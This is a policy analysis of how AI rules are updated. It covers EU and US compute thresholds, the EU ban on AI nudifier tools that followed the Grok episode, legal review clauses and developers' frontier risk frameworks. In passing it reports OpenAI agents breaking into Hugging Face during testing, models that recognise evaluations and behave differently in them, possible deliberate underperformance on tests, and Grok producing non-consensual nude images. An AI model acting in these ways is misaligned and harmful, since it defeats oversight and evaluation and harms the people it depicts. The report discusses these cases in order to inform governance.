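Frontier compute seems to have grown about as fast as the study projected. Leading models in late 2026 are associated with about 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Compute growing 4.5-fold a year from 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, when Parliament and the Council agreed on the AI Act, would reach about 8 × 10^26 by November 2026. The match is only rough evidence, since few developers publish their compute.

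On that figure, the EU threshold is now about a hundredth of the compute used in the largest runs. The study's proposed threshold of 10^26 would be a tenth, and its example of an automatic link would set the threshold at the same level. But if growth continued at the same rate, 10^26 would also fall to a hundredth of the largest runs by about the middle of 2028.

Efficiency is harder to check. Erben and colleagues cite DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as examples of developers reaching a given level of capability with less compute, and note that algorithmic breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. They warn that such gains could overtake the growth in compute and force regulators to lower thresholds. Outsiders might be slow to notice these gains because, among the companies that had recently released reasoning models, the study found that only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods.

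If efficiency began to improve sixfold a year while the largest runs kept growing 4.5-fold, the regulator would have to cut the threshold from 10^25 FLOP to about 1.7 × 10^24 within a year to hold capability constant. A threshold automatically tied to the largest run would instead rise to 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A model trained with just under that amount would be as capable as one that had needed about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP a year earlier.

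METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) deals more directly with training. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Using records OpenAI had just published of its models' loss on the company's own code, METR calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to compute, would suggest a slowdown.

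### The American dispute over 10^25

While European experts were recommending an increase from 10^25 to 10^26, Anthropic proposed a US federal threshold of 10^25, a tenth of California's and New York's. A year earlier, in its statement endorsing SB 53, Anthropic had described California's 10^26 threshold as an acceptable starting point that might miss some powerful models.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) would cover a developer only if it develops models requiring more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic adds that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall, and that a capability threshold may make sense later.

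The argument became heated in October, when Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, confirmed that the draft translated the framework into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reported that the bill would let the government block a model's release if it imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. By 20 October Anthropic was on the defensive, according to Semafor's *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026).

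David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the 10^25 threshold itself. In a post of 17 October, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier and predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. On 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation, Sacks added that large companies could absorb the costs of such rules more easily than small ones.

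Sacks is right that 10^25 FLOP is no longer a large training run. A run of that size takes about 7 million chip-hours on H100 chips at 40% of peak speed. Assuming a chip rents for $2 an hour, it would cost about $14 million, which many start-ups could raise. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million on the same assumptions.

The objection is weak against the June framework. A start-up that had spent $14 million on training would come nowhere near meeting the revenue or research test, however capable its model was. Because the framework excludes developers mainly by company size, a low compute threshold has much smaller drawbacks.

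The draft bill is more exposed. According to Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, it has two tiers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^25 operations. A $500 million revenue test apparently defines the upper tier, and the main duties seem to fall on the biggest companies. The lower tier could still be large, because the draft counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning (adapting an existing model to a new purpose). On one reading, a small company that fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B would become a frontier developer, because Meta's original run was already above the threshold.

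Other critics thought the bill was too weak. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called it "remarkably rigid" because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The bill would also override state frontier AI laws, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Cimino responded that Anthropic would revise the language on state law.

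Several competing federal proposals were in circulation by then, and they use different triggers.

| Proposal | Main trigger | Test of company size |
|---|---|---|
| House draft of the Great American AI Act, June 2026 | 10^26 operations | Revenue |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | 10^25 FLOP | AI revenue or research spending |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 10^26 operations | Revenue and AI spending, for the upper tiers |
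| Anthropic's draft bill, September 2026 | 10^25 operations, including fine-tuning | Revenue, apparently for the upper tier |
| Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act | Capability | Not a compute threshold |

The June House draft largely follows state definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act keeps the same compute threshold of 10^26 but divides developers into three tiers, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. Any developer above the threshold must report incidents and publish information about its models. The top tier, for companies with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would contain about five companies.

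Sacks and Anthropic disagree partly because they want the threshold to do different things. In his question about the frontier, Sacks assumes that the threshold should keep pace with the leading models, and by that standard 10^25 FLOP is clearly out of date. Anthropic based its figure on the compute it thinks a potentially dangerous model requires, so growth elsewhere in the industry gives it no reason to raise the figure. Evidence about what models trained with 10^25 FLOP can now do might resolve this disagreement, whereas better measurements of frontier compute would not.

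### Triggers based on capability

If the concern is what a model can do, the law could use capabilities as the trigger. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) argues, with reference to new model architectures, that more efficient training may make compute thresholds less relevant to regulators' goals. A capability trigger would not need updating each time researchers found a way to train the same model with less compute. It would also cover a model that improved greatly through post-training while its total compute hardly changed.

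King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that Warner's bill defines a frontier model by capability and can also cover a system that combines several models. Covering combined systems is useful for AI agents, because a group of them might not include any single model that stands out.

The main objection to using capability tests to trigger duties is that nobody knows a model's capabilities before training it. Developers usually know whether they will pass a compute threshold when they commit the chips, shortly before the main training run, and Erben and colleagues propose that they notify the regulator then. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during training and testing, so duties that started only after a completed evaluation could have started too late.

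Regulators can use compute to decide which training runs to watch. However, compute only weakly predicts a model's average performance across many tasks, and it does not reliably predict performance on any particular one. A developer that knows it will use 10^26 FLOP still can't be sure whether the resulting model will be skilled at designing pathogens.

Capability tests are also easier to dispute or manipulate than measures of training compute. Two laboratories can get different scores from the same model by giving it different tools or more time, and some models recognise tests and behave differently in them. A developer could also train a model to do badly on one known test while leaving its other abilities intact, but it can't reduce training compute much without making the model worse.

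In comments on a draft California policy report, the legal research organisation LawAI said that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, as a speed limit of 65 miles an hour is, and that governments use such limits anyway. It favours compute as a first filter, with capability evaluations as a complement. Under this arrangement, a developer whose model exceeded the compute threshold would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the heavier duties would depend on the results. The regulator could then set a fairly low compute threshold, because the developer of a harmless model would have to run only one round of tests. Setting the threshold too high would be as harmful as before, since models below it would never be tested.

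Erben and colleagues describe a further check that could narrow the gap before training. The regulator could ask developers to predict a model's test results from early evaluations, then compare the predictions with the actual results. If a developer's predictions were often wrong, that would show it did not understand how its models would behave, and the regulator could impose extra requirements.

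### Triggers based on the company

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, argues that rules for frontier AI should apply mainly to companies, with a trigger such as yearly spending on AI research or compute. A company's total spending is easier to define than a "model" when developers keep updating the same one. A spending trigger would also still cover a company that stopped training larger models and improved old ones through post-training instead. Erben and colleagues say this shift could make compute thresholds stop working altogether.

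The LessWrong post points out that under a test based on revenue alone, as in the earlier House draft, a lab with plenty of capital but no sales could train frontier models without facing any obligations. Counting spending helps, but it can discourage safety work. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts security and evaluation spending as AI development spending, so a company just below a tier would move closer to it by doing more safety work.

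A company trigger also misses small developers that find a much cheaper way to build a dangerous model, which is the case where efficiency gains matter most. A low compute threshold combined with a size test, as in Anthropic's framework, misses them too. Covering them requires either a compute threshold without a size exemption, which would also cover many harmless start-ups, or a power to designate individual models based on evidence of what they can do.

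## Revision by legislation and by statutory review clauses

A delegated act can't add a practice to the AI Act's list of prohibitions, so Parliament and the Council have to pass a new law. They have done this once, in July 2026, when they banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images of real people. The Act also has a review clause, a provision requiring someone to re-examine a law or list at set intervals. The Commission's review identified the lack of such a ban, but its report came out 13 days after negotiators had agreed to add one.

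### What Article 112 requires

The European Commission's *Article 112* sets several timetables for reviewing the EU AI Act. Once a year, the Commission must assess whether to amend the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, and send its findings to Parliament and the Council. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, it must consider whether the high-risk list needs new areas. It must also evaluate the whole Act by 2 August 2029.

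The Commission's yearly review doesn't have to cover the rules for general-purpose AI models, including the compute threshold, the criteria for designating a model and the definition of systemic risk. The first review that must cover all of these is the 2029 evaluation, so the dangers that frontier developers test for get the least frequent scrutiny.

The duty to conduct yearly reviews lasts only as long as the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts, so if Parliament or the Council blocked the renewal of that power in 2029, the reviews would end too.

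Article 112 requires the Commission to propose changes to the law only "if necessary". It sets no deadline for the Commission to act on a gap it has found or to explain why it won't.

### The first review

The first report was due in August 2025. *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had missed that deadline. The Commission finished the report on 20 May 2026, more than nine months late. This *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (European Commission, 2026) is the only such report on record, and the next assessment is due in 2026.

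The Commission set two conditions for recommending a new ban. The practice must undermine EU values or fundamental rights in a way that no existing ban covers, and other EU laws must leave a gap. The Commission looked for such practices by consulting member states through the AI Board, asking the public for comments and searching a database of incidents.

At a meeting in May 2025, most of the member states present said the list of bans needed no amendment, and nine confirmed this in writing. They argued that the bans had applied only since February and that nobody had yet enforced them. That is a good reason to delay rewriting existing bans but a weaker reason to delay adding new ones, because enforcing the current bans reveals little about harms that none of them covers.

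The public consultation ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025 and drew 547 responses. Just over a tenth of respondents proposed new bans, and several mentioned AI systems that generate nude images.

The most informative part was the incident search, in which officials sorted all 3,791 incidents that the OECD's monitor recorded between 1 January 2024 and 31 May 2025 by which part of the Act, if any, dealt with them. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, such as those on copyright and data protection. About 30%, or roughly 1,100, needed closer study, and two-thirds of those concerned practices that the Act banned or that there might be reason to ban.

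The European Commission identified a "potential regulatory gap" for sexual deepfakes. The AI Act already prohibited AI systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities, but the Commission concluded that these bans didn't apply to tools that make sexual deepfakes, because the tools don't manipulate their victims into doing anything harmful.

The review also looked at chatbots that offer therapy or companionship, which one member state and several other respondents had raised. The Commission thought that the existing bans might cover the most harmful ones, but that most self-help chatbots fit none of the listed high-risk uses. It promised to monitor them, but it does not have to consider adding a new area for them until August 2028.

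### From Grok to a ban

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X discovered that its chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs of people to remove their clothes. A user could reply to someone's picture with a request, and Grok would post the altered image publicly. Most of the targets were women, and some were children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

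X limited the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January and announced wider restrictions the following week. On 26 January the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. Under that law it could examine whether X had managed the risks of its service, but the law doesn't ban the image tools themselves. A 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to punish people who publish such images, but it doesn't prohibit the tools either.

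The Commission had already proposed a bill to amend the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025, mainly to simplify the Act and postpone its rules for high-risk systems. The proposal contained no new bans, although the Commission's own incident data had ended almost six months earlier. By 11 March, according to Bertuzzi, both lawmakers and governments were pushing to add a ban. The Commission had told Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, that the existing bans didn't cover sexual deepfakes.

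Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March, according to the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament’s first reading* (2026). Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May, as the technology blog Tech Jack Solutions reported. In the European Parliament's announcement of the deal, Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the bill, called the ban on AI "nudifier" apps "a key part of the Parliament's mandate". Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits him with leading the effort.

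The remaining steps were formalities, since the Council had promised in a letter of 13 May to approve the agreed text. The European Parliament reports that it passed the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council approved it on 29 June, and the presidents of both institutions signed it on 8 July (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*). It entered into force on 27 July, and the ban applied from 2 December.

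### Why it moved so fast

The ban moved quickly in large part because of what else was in the bill. Unless the bill passed in time, the rules for high-risk systems would apply from 2 August 2026, before companies had the technical standards they needed to comply. Parliament and the Council therefore had a strong reason to finish the bill by then, including anything they added to it.

Adding the ban by amendment also avoided the months of consultation and impact assessment that the Commission usually carries out before it proposes a law, so the new provisions had less preparation. The Commission published draft guidelines explaining them only on the day they began to apply.

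By luck, the Grok images appeared in January 2026, when a proposal to reopen the AI Act was already pending. If they had appeared a year earlier, there would have been no such proposal for another 322 days. The Commission could have drafted a separate bill, but that bill would have had no deadline to speed its passage.

Because the package combined the ban with the postponement of the high-risk rules, a member of Parliament who wanted the ban but objected to the postponement had to accept both or vote against both. The vote count is therefore a poor measure of support for the ban itself.

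### What the new ban covers

The text the European Union published on 24 July adds two prohibitions. One covers AI systems that, without explicit consent, generate or alter realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or that person in sexually explicit activities. The other covers child sexual abuse material and has no consent exception.

A company breaks the law by putting such a system on the market if the system is intended to produce the material, as "nudifier" apps are. It also breaks the law if it lacks adequate safeguards and the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that users can get without significant technical changes. The second provision matters most for general-purpose chatbots such as Grok, whose makers can say they never intended this use.

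The explanatory text of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Regulators can therefore expect better protection as techniques improve, without another change to the law.

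The ban has several limits:

- It doesn't cover cartoons, physically impossible bodies or images of people who can't be identified.
- It allows partial nudity if no intimate parts are visible. Many of the Grok pictures put women in bikinis, and those that exposed nothing more would probably remain legal under the Act.
- It allows changes to an existing intimate image, such as a brighter background, that don't make it more revealing or more explicit.
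- It applies to someone using an AI system only if that person's purpose is to make the prohibited material. The Act also excludes personal, non-professional use, so a teenager who undresses a classmate's photo is a matter for the criminal law.

These limits make the ban easier to defend in court as a restriction on free expression and business.

### The first days of enforcement

Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still available in Germany and Italy on 2 December. The sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. To avoid using a real person's photo, the investigators uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture to ten sites. None refused it because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free.

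The test doesn't prove that the sites broke the law, because the person in the picture didn't exist. But their main protection seems to be a box that users tick to confirm they have consent. The European Parliament and Council expect tools made for this purpose to collect and demonstrate consent reliably, and a ticked box does neither. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators will need either to see how the sites process images or to have a legal way to test the sites with donated photos.

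National authorities share enforcement with the AI Office, and some are barely ready. Austria had still not named an authority, according to the country's Green party (Grüne, 2026). *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported that Ireland's AI office was five months old. Of the ten nudification sites, only one, which operates under Estonian law, appeared to be down.

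The Commission started with the companies that lead users to the apps. It asked Google, Apple and Meta how they were preventing the spread of nudifiers, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. These requests rely on the Digital Services Act. Under the AI Act, the makers of the tools face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but a small anonymous operator outside Europe may be hard to find. The draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so the final version will come at least five weeks after the ban took effect.

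### How long it took

The revision lag depends heavily on what counts as the first evidence. Grok drew wide attention to AI-generated nude images of real people, but tools for making them had existed for years. In June 2019 the news site Motherboard described DeepNude, an app that altered photos of women to make them look nude, and its creator withdrew it within days. In 2020 the security company Sensity found that a bot on the messaging service Telegram had been used to make such images of more than 100,000 women. Both reports appeared before the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021.

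The table takes Parliament's amendments of 26 March 2026 as the formal proposal and the signature of 8 July as adoption.

| First evidence | Days to proposal | Days to adoption | Days to application |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNude report, 26 June 2019 | 2,465 | 2,569 | 2,716 |
| End of the Commission's incident data, 31 May 2025 | 299 | 403 | 550 |
| Grok episode, counted from 1 January 2026 | 84 | 188 | 335 |

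The lag is almost seven and a half years if measured from DeepNude, and more than 90% of it passed before anyone formally proposed a ban. The earlier date is better for judging the whole system, because by 2019 journalists had shown what the tools did and whom they harmed. Cheaper and better image models later made the harm much larger, so a legislator in 2019 could reasonably have seen a smaller problem. But the original Act dealt with deepfakes mainly by requiring labels, which do little for someone whose nude image is already circulating.

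The Grok date is more useful for judging how fast Parliament and the Council can act once they want to. On that measure, the largest part of the delay came after adoption. Companies had 147 days from signature to adapt their systems, while the legislature took 104 days to turn Parliament's amendments into law.

The bill entered into force three days after publication "as a matter of urgency", but the stated reason was the approaching start date for the rest of the AI Act. The postponement of the high-risk rules took effect in time, while the ban did not apply for another 128 days. Developers of general-purpose systems needed some of that time to build safeguards. The law could have applied immediately to sites whose only purpose was to undress people, since they had nothing to adapt.

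### Review clauses in the United States

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether the Legislature should update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider technical developments, scientific literature, recognised standards, comparable federal and international thresholds, and comments from industry, academics and others.

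All three definitions concern who has duties under the law. The definition of catastrophic risk, which lists the harms, isn't among them. The department can therefore recommend a new compute threshold, but it has no duty to consider whether California should cover manipulation, or cyberattacks that a criminal directs step by step. It could still raise these issues.

The Legislature is free to ignore the advice. If it acted on a recommendation made on 1 January 2027 as quickly as it did on SB 53, a new threshold could become law around late September 2027 and would normally apply from January 2028. At the 4.5-fold annual growth rate used in the previous section, the largest training runs would by then use 4.5 times as much compute as when the department gave its advice.

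New York's RAISE Act gives oversight to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. The office is to publish yearly reports, which it could use to point out an outdated definition. But the threshold of 10^26 FLOP is in the statute, which an agency's rules can't override, so changing the threshold would apparently take another act of the legislature. The office has not yet completed a reporting cycle.

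New York's switch to a revenue test came about three months after Governor Hochul signed the original act, which shows that the legislature can revise the law quickly. But the speed came from a political bargain rather than a review, because she and the legislative leaders had agreed on the changes before she signed.

The federal government held the strongest power in the United States to update AI thresholds, but that power no longer exists. President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models and computing clusters developers had to report, and to update the definition regularly. Until the Secretary did so, default thresholds of 10^26 operations applied to most models and 10^23 to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The threshold for biological models was lower because even a fairly small one might help someone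 design a pathogen.

The Commerce Department began to use the power in September 2024, when it proposed a reporting rule that kept the threshold for models at 10^26 operations but raised the networking speed in the definition of a computing cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The department never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

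California and New York later wrote the order's main threshold, 10^26, into their laws, but neither adopted the lower threshold for biological models. Both also left out the order's mechanism meant to keep the threshold current, and neither gave an agency the power to change the number.

### A duty to report and a power to change

| Provision | Who reviews | How often | Can the reviewer change the text? |
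|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, banned practices | European Commission | Yearly | No, it can only propose a law |
| AI Act, high-risk uses | European Commission | Yearly | Yes, within existing areas, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| California SB 53, covered models and developers | Department of Technology | Yearly, from January 2027 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly reports | Apparently not the statutory definitions |
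| US executive order of 2023, revoked | Secretary of Commerce | Regularly, as needed | Yes |

A duty to report forces an agency to collect evidence that nobody else may be collecting, and it gives legislators something to cite. Parliament and the Council, for example, referred to the yearly review when they explained why they were amending the list of bans. But a duty to report works only if the report comes in time. The Commission's report came after the deal, so its analysis of 3,791 incidents could only have influenced the negotiations through what officials had already shared, such as the letter to Lagodinsky.

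A power to change the text is faster but not always more reliable. The Commission has not used its power to change the EU's compute threshold, and the Commerce Department lost its power when the order that created it was revoked. If Congress had put an updating power in a statute, a new president could not have revoked it, but officials could still have chosen not to use it.

A provision could combine the two by requiring a response to each report. The agency would report by a fixed date, and the legislature or the Commission would then have a set period, such as six months, to propose a change or publish its reasons for refusing. None of the clauses in the table requires this. Under a six-month deadline, a Commission report delivered on time in August 2025 would have required a response by February 2026, whether or not a scandal had occurred.

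### What legislation does well, and what it waits for

Legislation covers companies that would never sign a code of practice or publish a safety policy, such as the operators of nudifier sites. It also covers every large developer whose chatbot can make the same kind of images, and it lets victims complain to a regulator or go to court.

Legislation also settles questions that experts can't. Deciding whether to ban a tool with some lawful uses means weighing the safety of the people depicted against free expression. Elected representatives have a better claim to decide this than a scientific panel or a company, and their decision is harder to reverse than an executive order.

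The main weakness is that legislators respond more readily to a conspicuous scandal than to a long record of incidents. Thousands of recorded incidents produced a cautious paragraph in a late report, whereas one chatbot's behaviour on a public network led to a formal proposal within three months. Sexual deepfakes drew legislators' attention because they had identifiable victims, an obvious culprit and a harm anyone could understand. A model that can help design a pathogen produces no such images, and if legislators need a comparable shock before they act on that danger, the shock could be a catastrophe.

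Hugging Face reported the intrusion by OpenAI's agents eight days after the Digital Omnibus was signed, too late for legislators to use that bill to rewrite the AI Act's research exemption. The other two proposals in the Commission's digital package concern data rules and business wallets, so they are poorly suited to changing the exemption. Unless the Commission proposes another amendment sooner, the next scheduled chance to reconsider it is the evaluation due in August 2029.

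## The EU code of practice and developers' own risk frameworks

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice requires its signatories, which include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to assess four specified risks and look for any other systemic risks that their models could pose. If a signatory finds one, it must assess that risk too, without anyone having to amend the list.

This could be much faster than adopting a delegated act or a new law. But the company responsible for searching for new risks would also face the burden of dealing with any it found.

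### How a signatory searches

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) treats CBRN harm, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation as systemic risks from the start. To identify others, a signatory lists possible risks, analyses each one and decides which are systemic. It must complete the full risk assessment, including this search, at least before it puts a model on the market.

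When the signatory compiles the list, it must draw on examples in the code, which include major accidents, threats to critical infrastructure, loss of privacy, harm to public mental health, concentration of power and non-consensual intimate images. Several of these are not on any of the shared lists. Harm to mental health could include emotional dependence on AI companions. The code mentioned intimate images almost six months before the Grok episode, and a year before the EU's 2026 amending regulation banned tools that make them.

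The signatory then checks each candidate risk against the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires the risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Other features, such as harm that could happen quickly or be hard to reverse, count in favour of including a risk.

The code also lists 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies and 13 features of a model's design, release or surroundings as possible causes of systemic risk. These include recognising an evaluation, evading human oversight and colluding with other models. OpenAI's agents did similar things in the 2026 breach. The code had therefore given developers reason to examine these behaviours a year before the breach, although it treats them as causes of risk rather than risk categories.

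The requirement that a risk be specific to advanced capabilities can exclude many candidates. Fairly weak models can hold an affectionate conversation or alter a photograph to make a person appear nude, so a company could consider emotional dependence and fake nude images in good faith and then exclude both. It could also decide to include emotional dependence, because a model that remembers more and reads moods better may create stronger attachments. The code initially leaves that judgement to the signatory.

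When a risk passes the test, the signatory must write scenarios for how the harm could occur, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and set criteria for an acceptable level of risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead. Each additional risk therefore adds work and may delay a release, while a rival that finds no additional risks avoids both.

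### The sources a developer must consult

Signatories have to gather information that isn't tied to one model. The code suggests eight methods, including literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts, expert interviews and consultations with affected communities. These are examples, and each signatory decides how much depth is appropriate, so a company studying emotional dependence could interview hundreds of users or read a few papers.

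Signatories must also consider what they know about their own model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses, so companies can learn from each other's accidents. After OpenAI's breach became public, other signatories with comparable models had to take it into account in their next assessment.

Outside researchers may also ask questions that the developer never considered. The code requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. A company can't normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. However, the code grants this access to help monitor risks that the developer has already identified, so an evaluator who wants to study a different harm has a weaker claim to it.

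The last source could be the most useful for updating the lists. Signatories must take into account relevant information from the AI Office, the EU's scientific panel and other initiatives that the office endorses for this purpose. If the office published a warning about emotional dependence, every signatory would have to consider it when compiling its next list. The panel could create the same obligation by publishing an opinion, even though its formal alerts can't add a category. Neither body would need the approval of Parliament or the Council.

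This only works if officials notice the danger. In a July 2025 statement, the experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter warned that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for scanning the frontier of AI development. They wanted a foresight unit staffed by people with a strong technical record. The scientific panel has since added expertise, but its members work part-time and its first projects closely follow the existing categories. Even when officials provide information about a risk, a signatory only has to consider it and can still conclude that the risk isn't systemic.

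### No clear case of an unlisted risk

The three developers' public frameworks contain no clear example of a company finding a systemic risk through this process and adding it to the EU's four. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and EU requirements, lists only those four. Google DeepMind has four similar domains and promises to keep looking for others. Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework covers the EU's four and mentions AI sabotage alongside loss of control.

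The closest example is in Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. One of its thresholds covers AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate research in important fields, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself, which could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. The EU's loss-of-control category mentions AI that improves AI, but none of the four categories clearly covers a sudden lead in robotics or conventional weapons. For now, Anthropic tests only for automated AI research. There is also no evidence that the threshold came from the code's search.

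Companies may have identified more risks in private. OpenAI describes its governance document as a public summary of the framework it maintains under the code, and the AI Office receives unredacted frameworks. The office could publish how many additional risks signatories have identified, without naming the companies. Outsiders would then have some idea whether the duty has any effect.

The lack of public examples could mean that the four categories already cover the most serious dangers, or that companies have little reason to look beyond them. It is hard to tell which. For example, Grok's developer, xAI, signed the safety chapter in 2025, and the code's examples included intimate images, but the public doesn't know whether xAI examined that risk and excluded it or never examined it.

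### Keeping the code and the frameworks current

Each signatory must have a written framework that explains how it manages systemic risks. It has to assess the framework every 12 months from the date it puts a model on the market, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate. A near miss involving a similar model can be such a reason, so an accident at one company may require others to review their frameworks early.

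In the assessment, the company checks whether it has followed its framework and whether the framework suits its current models and those it expects over the next 12 months. Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog with reasons. The company must give the AI Office the full text within five business days of confirming it.

Reviews of the code itself are less frequent. The Commission expects the AI Office to coordinate updates at least every two years, according to *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. CADE adds that technological developments, emerging risks or experience with enforcement may prompt changes. The Commission set out this expectation in its August 2025 opinion on the code, so the first update would be due around August 2027. The chairs of the drafting group had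 proposed a similar interval but also wanted a procedure for emergency updates.

In 2026 the Commission worked on how signatories should interpret the code's existing text. At a meeting with signatories on 17 July, the AI Office explained how data on real-world use could help companies find risks after release, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

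The code divides responsibility for risk inside a company into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, analyses these duties and provides a checklist. Such guidance can change what signatories do within months, but it can't add a fifth specified risk to the code.

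### How the three developers revise their frameworks

Anthropic has the clearest procedure. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help it pursue its public mission. The company publishes each new version with a changelog by the day it takes effect. An outside reviewer checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures.

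Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate. This closely resembles the EU code's rule. Unnamed "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the new version. The framework lists the changes in version 3.1 but gives only dates for earlier versions.

OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and first revised it 16 months later, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

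| Developer and date | Main change to risks or thresholds | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Adds automated AI research; self-replication now leads to more tests, no longer directly to stronger safeguards | AI research could cause rapid, unpredictable advances; the original replication level didn't justify the safeguards |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state CBRN programmes with moderate resources; splits AI research in two | To clarify when models need stronger safeguards |
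| OpenAI, April 2025 | Drops persuasion; creates a group of research categories | Other policies will deal with persuasion; research categories don't yet meet the criteria for tracking |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Adds harmful manipulation | Builds on its research into how AI manipulates people |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry | One company can't control the total risk |
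| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Adds lower thresholds; merges misalignment with AI research | To cover harms that are significant but not severe |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Covers the EU's four risks in a new document | To meet legal requirements |

OpenAI's research categories cover risks that don't yet meet all five of the company's criteria for tracked risks. In April 2025, OpenAI named five such categories: long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological risks. The company is developing tests and accounts of how each harm could happen. This partly solves the problem that new risks are hard to measure, because researchers can work on a risk before it meets all the criteria. But placing a risk in a research category doesn't trigger the safeguards that apply to tracked risks.

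*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on the blog thezvi, objects that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, named and measurable threats. The EU's search duty partly answers this objection, because signatories have to consider harms that nobody has yet named or measured.

Anthropic's 2025 thresholds referred to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but the current ones cover only chemical and biological weapons. Radiological and nuclear threats remain in its compliance framework. The changelog doesn't explain this change separately and refers readers to another post for the reasons behind the February rewrite.

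### A threshold that keeps moving

Anthropic has had particular trouble defining when AI has automated AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the existing threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would have liked. It changed the definition in the rewrite two weeks later, and again in April and July.

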